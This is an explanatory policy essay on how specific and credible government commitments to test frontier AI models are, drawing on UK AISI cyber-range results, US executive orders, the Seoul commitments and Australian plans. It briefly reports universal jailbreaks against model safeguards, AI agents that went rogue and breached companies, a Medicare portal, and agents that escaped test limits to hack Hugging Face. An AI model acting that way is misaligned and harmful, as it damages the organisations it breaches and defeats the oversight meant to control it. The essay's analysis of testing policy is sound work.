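# What makes government AI safety testing commitments specific and credible

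## How governments came to test AI models

A government testing commitment is a public promise that officials or others will test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Governments have made such promises since 2023 in summit statements, executive orders, agreements with companies and statutes. They range from single-sentence pledges to requirements backed by fines, and they vary in how specific and credible they are. A promise is specific if an outsider could tell whether the government kept it. It is credible if law, money, institutions or the consequences of breaking it make the government likely to keep it even when doing so becomes inconvenient.

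The promises concern frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time, so the threshold changes with every major release. Their general-purpose nature matters for testing because a model that can write and repair software can often find security flaws in it too, and developers usually learn how well it does this only by testing it.

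### What a test consists of

An evaluator, the body that runs the tests or checks the developer's own, needs access to the model and often wants a version that customers never see. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give US government testers models with few or no guardrails, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. With the guardrails on, a model may refuse a tester's request for a working cyberattack, and the tester won't learn whether it could have produced one.

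Evaluators also set models tasks that probe for particular dangers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the plan for Britain's testing body, listed misuse first, meaning whether a model could make it meaningfully easier for someone to commit cybercrime or do harm with biology or chemistry. Evaluators call this extra help "uplift" and have not settled how to measure it. NIST, the US government's standards agency, is taking comments on a draft guide to the subject until February 2027. The British paper also listed harms to society, such as manipulation and bias, and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene. According to the paper, only governments can run some of the national security tests, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge.

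Testers also attack the safeguards that are supposed to stop a released model from helping with such things. They often look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that expert testers needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

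The last step is a written finding, which in Britain has never been a pass or a fail. The 2023 paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and said that the institute would take no responsibility for release decisions.

The British test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how the steps fit together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, ran the test. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that AISI had early access to the model. AISI had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare this one with its predecessors.

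In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI describes two sets of tasks. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so AISI had also built a simulated company network, or cyber range, named The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

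AISI concluded from these results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The range had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, so AISI declined to say whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed on another range, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI expected that a larger token budget would have raised the scores. The write-up advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

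Within eight months, The Last Ones was no longer a hard test. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had beaten a tougher range in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that nobody was defending the network. The abstract of the accompanying report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. The result therefore measures what the models can do rather than what a customer can get from the public version.

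### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Before November 2023, most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, was the first concerted attempt to change this. Ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, endorsed a statement that the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). It said that models should be tested for harmful capabilities both before and after release, and that governments had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluations happen. A UK government press release described this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

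The commitments were loosely worded. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing, and would share results where they could do so safely and appropriately. The UK took the most concrete step by launching its AI Safety Institute and asking it to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The United States set up an institute inside NIST at about the same time. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four big developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access to their models.

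Three days before the Bletchley statement, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which went further than the statement on paper. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the Commerce Department. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met this definition were covered even if they had safeguards.

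Since nobody can read "serious risk" off a model in advance, the order added a numerical line to serve until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. It caught any model whose training had used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company above the line had to report:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work against sophisticated threats;
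- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which are enough to run a copy), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The reporting section required only disclosure. It set no score that a model had to reach and gave the department no power to stop a release. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to hand over the results of whatever tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run few tests had little to report. There was still no common standard for the tests when the requirement took effect in January 2024, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.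 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The companies made their own promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu, and others joined later. Each company promised to assess its models' risks before release, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. If no precaution could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. The text mentions governments as one possible source of outside evaluations, to be considered "as appropriate", so a company could have kept every commitment without giving any government a model to test.

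### Why governments returned to testing in 2026

The second Trump administration began by removing its predecessor's AI rules, and by early 2026 federal testing relied on voluntary agreements. Anthropic then announced Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications by itself. It at first shared the model with only some 50 organisations, so that they could repair their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, but the White House still took Anthropic's claims seriously. About a month after the announcement, NIST said that an interagency group would test models for national security risks before release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary review of new models' hacking abilities. By the time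 the White House had settled the details in August, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had gone rogue and breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

Incidents like these are a problem for pre-deployment testing, which is done before customers or the public get a model, because an agent can do damage while its developer is still building or trying it out. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several of the practices for managing them have fallen behind. Testing promised "before release" may therefore come too late for some of the risks that revived interest in testing.

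### Three meanings of "testing commitment"

People use the phrase for three different undertakings, and a government can keep one of them while doing nothing about the other two.

One kind of commitment is a promise to build testing capacity, meaning staff, money, computers and methods. Most of what governments promised at Bletchley was of this kind. Britain kept its promise, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. But a government with an excellent institute may still not get access to an important model until its public release.

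A promise to test particular models is more demanding because it needs the developer's cooperation. NIST's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests. Another government can also hinder testing. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release and reversed that request only in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

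The law can also impose a duty on developers, which binds the company instead of the state. It may require a company to test its own models, report the results, or submit the models to someone else's tests. Order 14110 required the reporting. The Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to assess their models, are voluntary and no government can enforce them, so they do not create such a duty.

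Announcements often leave unclear whether testing is voluntary or mandatory. In May 2026, the US government said it would evaluate cutting-edge models before their public release. The companies concerned had agreed to this voluntarily, and no rule required other developers to do the same, but the announcement made it sound as though developers had to take part.

### The main jurisdictions

In the United States, federal testing is voluntary and runs partly through a centre at NIST. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025), and now appears on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). California and New York have passed their own laws, which place duties on large frontier developers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an experienced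 public tester that works with developers by agreement and is not seeking to impose requirements on them. The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Australia, which joined the Bletchley statement, now has its own AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with the Australian institute to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings.

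## What makes a testing commitment specific

A testing commitment is specific if outsiders could later tell whether the government had broken it. It has to describe events that outsiders can observe, such as a published result or a company's refusal to hand over a model, and give a date for them. Without a date, officials can always reply that the work is still going on. In April 2024, the British institute was still waiting for access to most of the big developers' models, but it was hard to say that anyone had broken the Bletchley pledge because the statement did not specify what each company had to do or by when.

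The length, ambition and technical detail of a testing commitment are poor guides to how specific it is. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), Australia's main statement of AI policy, devotes pages 28 to 32 to its action on reducing harms without committing the government to test a particular kind of model by a particular date. A pledge that no dangerous model will ever reach the public is very ambitious, but nobody can check it until someone defines "dangerous". A more modest pledge that an institute will publish a test report every March is easy to check. A government can also describe cyber ranges and uplift studies at length without promising to run any, while a rule that no company may release a model until the minister has posted a signed certificate online is easy to check despite having no technical content.

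*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, measures how closely an international agreement resembles law on three scales. Obligation is how firmly the agreement binds its parties. Precision is how unambiguously its rules define what the parties must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The Seoul commitments bound no company in law and gave no outside body the authority to interpret them, but they were fairly precise on one point, that each company would publish a safety framework before the summit in France. Order 14110 was binding, defined exactly what it covered and left the Commerce Department to write a better definition.

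Specificity is close to what Abbott and his co-authors call precision, but it also requires that outsiders can see the relevant facts. Obligation and delegation mostly affect credibility. They matter for specificity only because a court or regulator can give a vague rule a definite meaning, whereas a government that has delegated nothing interprets its own promise.

### Seven questions

An outsider who wants to know whether a testing commitment is specific can look for answers to seven questions:

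1. Which models does it cover?
2. Who tests them?
3. What access does the tester get?
4. When does the testing happen?
5. What result counts as too dangerous?
6. Who receives the findings?
7. What happens after a bad result, or if nobody runs the test?

If a commitment leaves out a detail, a developer can usually comply without serving its purpose. If it doesn't specify what access testers get, the developer can give them a version of the model with its guardrails on. If it doesn't specify when testing must happen, a test a month after release will satisfy it. A commitment can also be specific on one point and vague on another. Executive Order 14110 gave an exact figure for which models it covered, but none for what counted as a dangerous test result.

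*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a similar list. Its chapter on gaps has ten headings, six of which closely match the questions: defining harms and acceptable risks, legal powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop. The other four (controls on training and internal use, safeguards for irreversible releases, liability, and protection for whistleblowers) go beyond testing.

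De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, proposed a shorter list. The essay concerns the American scheme for reviewing models before release, but its questions would suit any such scheme:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get access to a model under review, and by what criteria?
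- What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy judges a testing commitment by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer questions about it. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

The two lists largely overlap. Both include coverage, timing and reporting, and De Mooy's question about time limits also concerns results and consequences. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay while more evidence comes in, or restriction under a named legal power. Each decision would come with written reasons tied to published standards. If the time ran out without a decision, the developer could go ahead.

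They differ partly because De Mooy was writing about a review that already had a reviewer. The president had given the job to a group led by the National Security Agency and asked developers to hand over models for up to thirty days, so De Mooy doesn't separately ask who tests or what the testers can see. De Mooy uses "access" to mean which outside organisations may use a new model while the public still can't. The question about appeals has no counterpart among the seven. An outsider can tell whether a government kept its promise to test without knowing whether the developer could contest the finding. But developers may care as much about the right to written reasons and an appeal as about the result threshold, so a government that wants companies to cooperate has good reason to answer that question too.

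De Mooy argues that a government can publish its testing criteria without helping adversaries, citing American export controls, which have for decades combined public thresholds with classified methods. The rules specified encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures so that companies could work out their obligations, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Testing could work the same way. Outsiders need to know which models are tested, how long the review lasts and what the results are, none of which requires seeing the test questions.

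### Rewriting a vague pledge

A common kind of pledge might read, "The government will work with industry to ensure that advanced AI models are appropriately tested for serious risks." Such a pledge is very hard to break because one meeting with one developer counts as working with industry, and the government can decide later what "advanced", "appropriately" and "serious" mean.

A commitment that "advanced AI models" will be "tested" for "serious risks" needs to define each of those terms. Companies need to be able to tell which of their models count as advanced, and the usual measure is training compute, the number of operations used in training. A public register can cover models that fall below the compute threshold but still look dangerous. The commitment also needs to say who will test the model, which version they will test, and when. Finally, it needs to define "serious risks" as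 measurable test results, and AISI's test of Mythos Preview provides some figures that could be used for this.

The clause on what happens next takes more care. A natural draft would bar release until the developer's safeguards stop every attack. But AISI has found some way past the safeguards of every system it has tried, so that clause would work as a ban. A time limit on the attackers gives a condition that a developer could meet. With all seven answers in place, the pledge might read:

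> The national institute will test every general-purpose model on its public register before the developer releases it. The register includes every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any other model the institute adds with written reasons. At least 30 days before release, the developer will give the institute the model with and without its safeguards. The institute will give the model without safeguards ten attempts to take over a reference network, with 100 million tokens for each. If it succeeds three times or more, the developer may not release the model until expert testers have spent 40 hours on its safeguards without getting past them. The institute will send its findings to the developer and the minister, and will publish the result and the dates of the test within 60 days. A developer that releases an untested model will pay 2% of its annual turnover. If the institute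 has not finished after 30 days, the developer may release the model, and the minister must explain the delay to parliament.

A journalist could now tell if either side broke the commitment. If a company announces a model of the size covered and no result appears within 60 days, something has gone wrong, and the journalist can use the text to work out where to look. The last sentence matters because it also binds the government. Without it, a slow institute could delay a release indefinitely without facing any consequences.

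The rewritten pledge is specific but may still be bad policy. It covers only hacking, so a model that helps people make biological weapons would pass. Mythos Preview, with its three takeovers, would have only just crossed the threshold in April 2026. By December, newer models were so far past the threshold that it would no longer have distinguished between leading models.

### Australia's plan and its critics

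Australia replaced a detailed proposal with a vague plan, then restored some of the detail. According to Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, the government spent two and a half years consulting and taking expert advice on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The consultation found that existing laws could not deal with the risks. The guardrails would have placed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on companies that supply or use AI in high-impact settings. Ed Husic, the minister behind them, lost the portfolio in a reshuffle in May 2025, and the government later dropped the proposal with almost no explanation. In February 2026 it also scrapped a planned body of expert advisers, after spending 15 months and A$200,000 convening it.

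The National AI Plan of December 2025 replaced the guardrails. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* described it as a shift from a more safety-oriented strategy towards investment and economics. The plan's safety chapter, published online as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, announces an AI Safety Institute that will "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms". The chapter promises little more about testing. "Action 7: Mitigate harms" lists eight areas of work, including consumer law, deepfakes, copyright, medical software and privacy. Only one, the science of AI safety, deals with the capabilities of advanced systems as such, and there the government promises to build expertise so that it knows when and how to respond. The chapter later mentions that Australia takes part in joint safety testing with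 other countries' institutes.

The best-known criticism of the plan's brevity is the headline of Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* ("dot point" is Australian for a bullet point). The headline is unfair to the chapter as a whole but about right for the promise to test models. The article itself covers other weaknesses: Australia has at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory policies on how governments may use AI, courts have heard almost no test cases in areas such as negligence and discrimination law, and the plan leaves unclear how the promised monitoring will happen or who will pay for it. According to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney said the plan "uses all the right language" but warned that Australians could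 remain exposed to harm unless the government carried out reforms.

In the plan, the government argues that Australia already has strong laws, most of which apply whatever the technology, and that existing regulators know their own sectors best. It says a flexible approach lets them respond as risks appear, and that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary. This is a reasonable answer for many harms from using AI. For example, laws against misleading customers still apply when a company does it with a chatbot. But this argument does not settle who examines a new model's hacking ability before release. The government also does not specify what would trigger intervention, so an outsider could not tell when a failure to intervene would break its promise.

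Australia's AI Safety Institute has since described its work in more detail. It lists three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators, and to shape safe AI development and governance in Australia's interests. It has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, and Australia has contributed to joint exercises on how models perform across languages and on whether AI agents leak data or enable fraud. However, the description includes no threshold, deadline or power to require anything of a developer.

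In July 2026 the government announced legislated Australian Standards for AI, which White & Case's *Australian AI Update* interpreted as a reversal from voluntary to mandatory standards. The announcement shows that the government could be specific when it chose to. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a law that would make large data centres underwrite new electricity supply for their own use, pay their full share of grid connection costs, and cut their consumption when the grid needed it. On safety, they said only that the government would outline its consumer priorities in the coming weeks.

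Firmer promises about models came on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties for AI companies. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
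- permit independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the standards change.

A new regulator would supervise all this and could impose heavy penalties. OpenAI said that it would work with the government on the legislation.

EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had defined the companies covered only as developers of the most technologically advanced models, and had not yet given penalty amounts or a date for introducing the bill. More details would follow after further work and consultation. The table compares the three texts.

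| Question | National AI Plan, December 2025 | The Australian institute's stated duties | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | No class of model named | "Advanced and frontier" models, with no dividing line | Those of developers of the most technologically advanced models |
| Who tests? | The institute | The institute, with domestic and foreign partners | An independent evaluator, not named |
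| What access? | Not stated | Terms of the memorandums not given | Companies must permit assessment; depth not stated |
| When? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What result is too dangerous? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who receives the findings? | Government bodies; some research for the public | Government bodies; some reports for the public | The government for incidents, the public for frameworks; test results not stated |
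| What happens next? | Regulators may act under existing law | The institute advises regulators | "Significant" penalties for companies that break the rules |

In Abbott's terms, the November proposal would greatly raise obligation and delegation, because it would legally bind companies and have a regulator apply the rules. Precision has risen much less. One part is already checkable, since a company that turned an evaluator away would plainly be in breach. But nobody has promised to send an evaluator, so every company could comply without any test taking place.

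A parliamentary committee had made more specific recommendations to the government a month earlier. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents, and letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies could examine those models early. These recommendations partly specify who would test the models, what access they would have and when, but neither is among the six duties. The committee's final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of them is yet law.

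### Whether specific commitments make AI safer

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Testing costs developers time and governments money, so both will do less of it where the wording lets them.
2. Specific wording lets outsiders notice when they do less.
3. Governments and developers that expect outsiders to notice will test more.
4. More testing leads someone to fix or hold back dangerous models.

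The claim about cost is plausible, and the slow start to access in Britain fits it, although the companies may have had other reasons for the delay. Specific wording almost by definition helps outsiders notice when a commitment is broken, provided they can get the facts. Whether exposure changes anyone's behaviour depends on its consequences, and so on the commitment's credibility. The link from testing to safer models is the least certain, and even a specific commitment would make nobody safer if the test were uninformative. In the Mythos case, Anthropic itself chose to limit the first release, and AISI's write-up only gave organisations advice on their defences.

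Specific rules also help people who care more about investment than about safety. Two academics, Bello y Villarino and Fraser, quote Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, calling regulatory certainty "one of the important insurance policies we have". They agree that predictability matters for innovation but doubt that the Australian plan provides it.

Critics of precise rules say the rules go out of date quickly. A training compute threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models as developers learn to get more from each operation, and the invented result threshold above was out of date in eight months. Developers can also game precise rules. De Mooy points out that they can arrange a training run to stay under a compute limit, or add abilities afterwards through cheaper methods such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Gaming is a real weakness of any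 single number, but it is a weaker argument for vague commitments, which a developer can satisfy without looking for a loophole. De Mooy proposes treating the number as a first screen, backing it with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after training, and giving someone the authority to update it.

A more fundamental objection is that precise rules can lock a mistake into law. Legal scholars have long debated this problem as the choice between rules and standards. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write because someone has to determine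 the right content in advance. Standards take more work to use because drivers have to guess what a court will think and each court has to decide afresh. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice when the same kind of conduct comes up often, and standards when it is rare or every case is different.

On that reasoning, standards seem to suit frontier AI. AISI studied about 30 systems in two years, far fewer than the drivers on a motorway, and the systems changed a good deal over that time. But what a standard requires is decided only after someone has acted. That is tolerable when a court can compensate the victim of a careless driver, but much less so when a developer has published a model's weights and nobody can take them back.

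The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues on practical grounds against putting details in statute. It advised the British government, which was then drafting an AI bill, to leave thresholds, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats largely to well-resourced authorities. Experts still disagreed about how to evaluate models, and every available threshold was an imperfect proxy for danger. A threshold of $100 million in training costs, which California was then considering, would exempt increasingly capable models as training became cheaper, and it would miss a small model built to do harm. The think tank expected regulators to need a combination of measures that they could update over time. The contributors included academics, civil society groups and staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Some of the people asking for flexibility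 therefore worked for companies that the bill would have bound, but the uncertainty about evaluation was real.

Parliament can take this advice and still make the commitment specific if the regulator publishes the details it sets. The number can then appear in a public document instead of the statute, roughly as the interim threshold in Order 14110 did. Delegation fails if the regulator never sets the details or keeps them secret. The Tony Blair Institute warned the government not to rush the bill, and two years later the Commons committee still listed Britain's lack of legal powers over model access as a gap.

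Some of the seven answers also last longer than others. Which models to cover, what access testers need and what result is too dangerous depend on the technology, so a regulator should be able to revise those answers. Who tests, when, who receives the findings and what happens next depend mainly on institutions, so a legislature can settle these questions with less risk that its answers will be wrong within a year. The legislature can also set deadlines for the regulator to publish and review the thresholds, and outsiders would see if the regulator missed either one.

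## What makes a testing commitment credible

A testing commitment can be specific without being credible, because precise wording does little by itself to stop ministers from breaking a promise that has become expensive or awkward to keep.

Credibility also differs from sincerity, which concerns only what ministers intend when they make the promise. Sincere ministers may back down two years later, or lose office to people who never agreed with them. A statute that a court would enforce is safer to rely on than a minister's sincerity, because even a minister who privately thinks testing is a waste of time may carry it out if the law requires it.

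### Why a sincere government may relent

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why good intentions are not enough. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to build houses, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the dams. People foresee this and build the houses. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out later, even though the government was honest and has learned nothing new.

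A promise to delay dangerous AI models has the same weakness. Suppose a new model would be worth 10 units to a country if its developer released it at once. Building good safeguards from the start would cost 2. Releasing the model without them would cause expected harm of 3. Holding back the finished model while the developer adds safeguards would cost 4 in all, because customers have to wait and rivals catch up. The country can then end up in one of three positions:

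- safeguards from the start: 10 − 2 = 8;
- release without safeguards: 10 − 3 = 7;
- delay until the developer adds safeguards: 10 − 4 = 6.

The government should announce that it will delay any model without safeguards. If a developer believes this, and a delay would cost it more than the safeguards, it will build them, and the country's payoff will be 8. But if the developer submits a model without safeguards anyway, the country gets 7 if the government lets the model through and 6 if the government delays it, so the government lets it through. A developer that expects this will skip the safeguards, and the country will get 7 instead of 8.

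More generally, let S be the cost of early safeguards, H the expected harm without them and D the loss from delay. Early safeguards are worth having when S < H, and the government gives way when H < D. If S < H < D, the promise fails even though the safeguards are worth having. If H > D, the government would hold the model back even without a promise. D grows with a model's commercial and military value, so the government is more tempted to relent as models become more useful. If relenting would cause the government an additional loss K, it gives way only when H + K < D. In the example, any K above 1 makes the threat believable.

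The example unrealistically assumes that everyone knows H. Test results leave a wide range of estimates, and a minister who wants a model released can pick a low one. The uncertainty also gives governments a fair reason to keep some discretion. If new evidence shows that the expected harm is only 0.5, a rigid rule would still impose a delay, causing a loss of 4 to prevent at most 0.5 in expected harm. A well-designed commitment would let the government respond to such evidence but make it hard to relent just because the model is valuable. For example, an independent body could be allowed to waive the delay if it published its reasons.

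### What can bind a government

A statute makes a testing commitment harder to abandon. Ministers who want to escape a statutory duty have to ask the legislature to change it, in public, and someone may take them to court in the meantime. Reversal is still possible, because no British parliament can bind its successors and a government with a large majority can repeal most laws within months. The wording also matters, since a law that says the minister "may" order a test still lets the minister decide not to.

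Another approach is to give the decision to people who don't face the temptation. Many governments dealt with the same problem with inflation by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, as Britain did in 1997. The equivalent for AI would be an evaluator whose head could not be dismissed by ministers over an inconvenient finding. One objection is that unelected testers should not decide how much danger a country accepts. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that this decision must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. But ministers could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the evaluator to judge whether a model exceeds it, just as British ministers set the inflation target and leave the Bank of England to decide how to meet it.

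Funding makes a promise to test more credible if it is secure for several years and nobody can quietly move it elsewhere. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million for AI security in the British Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gave no separate figure for testing, so a later government could cut the testing budget heavily without breaking the funding promise.

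Public deadlines are weaker, but they make delays visible. The same announcement committed AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and anyone can check whether it does. In October, by contrast, the government had said that details of its support for AI verification, the checking of claims about how developers build and test their systems, would follow "in the coming months". Parliament also gives the government two months to answer a select committee's report, so its reply to the business committee is due in January 2027.

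A deadline matters only if someone notices when the government misses it and can do something about it. Voters could punish a government for dropping a testing promise, but few follow the subject. Committees, journalists and allied governments follow it more closely but have less power. As chair of the Commons science committee, for example, Chi Onwurah can embarrass a minister but cannot make the government legislate. She wrote to the AI minister in September 2026 after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, set a deadline of 18 September for the reply and said she intended to publish it.

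Developers and foreign governments are also audiences, and they can punish a government for keeping its promise. A developer can threaten to launch its models elsewhere, and a powerful ally can threaten to stop sharing models. In the notation above, these threats raise D. A government that depends on imported models is more exposed to these threats than one whose own companies build them.

### Specific without being credible, and the reverse

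President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is a hard case because it was precise about coverage and reporting and also seemed to have legal force. A company that ignored it risked legal trouble.

But a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without asking Congress. Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Companies' reporting duty under the order had been in effect for about a year. On 23 January, Trump ordered agencies to review what they had done under Order 14110 and to undo anything that stood in the way of American AI leadership.

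Trump had never wanted the policy and had campaigned on ending it, so this was not time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense. A promise can fail because the government that made it is tempted to break it, or because a new government takes over. A statute offers some protection against both. Trump would have needed majorities in both houses of Congress to repeal an equivalent law. He might well have found them, but repeal would have taken longer.

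Britain's promise at Bletchley to invest in testing capacity shows that a vague promise can prove credible. No law required the government to keep it, yet AISI has survived changes of ruling party in 2024, name in 2025 and prime minister in 2026. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset". By then the institute had skilled staff, foreign partners and a reputation that ministers of both parties liked to mention abroad, and closing it would have meant losing these.

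Britain's promise was much easier to keep, which limits the comparison. Funding an institute takes a tiny share of public spending and does not require ministers to delay any company's product. AISI's survival is good evidence that Britain will keep testing the models it receives, but much weaker evidence that a British government would delay a popular model after a bad result.

### Britain's promise to legislate

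Labour's promise of an AI law would have tested this. Computer Weekly reported that, shortly before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee, then chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

Labour's manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, said that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this wording more tentative, and it promises only an attempt. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was more definite in November 2024, when he told a Financial Times conference that the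 bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning one that ministers do not run day to day. The bill would have given the agreements a basis in statute and the institute some independence.

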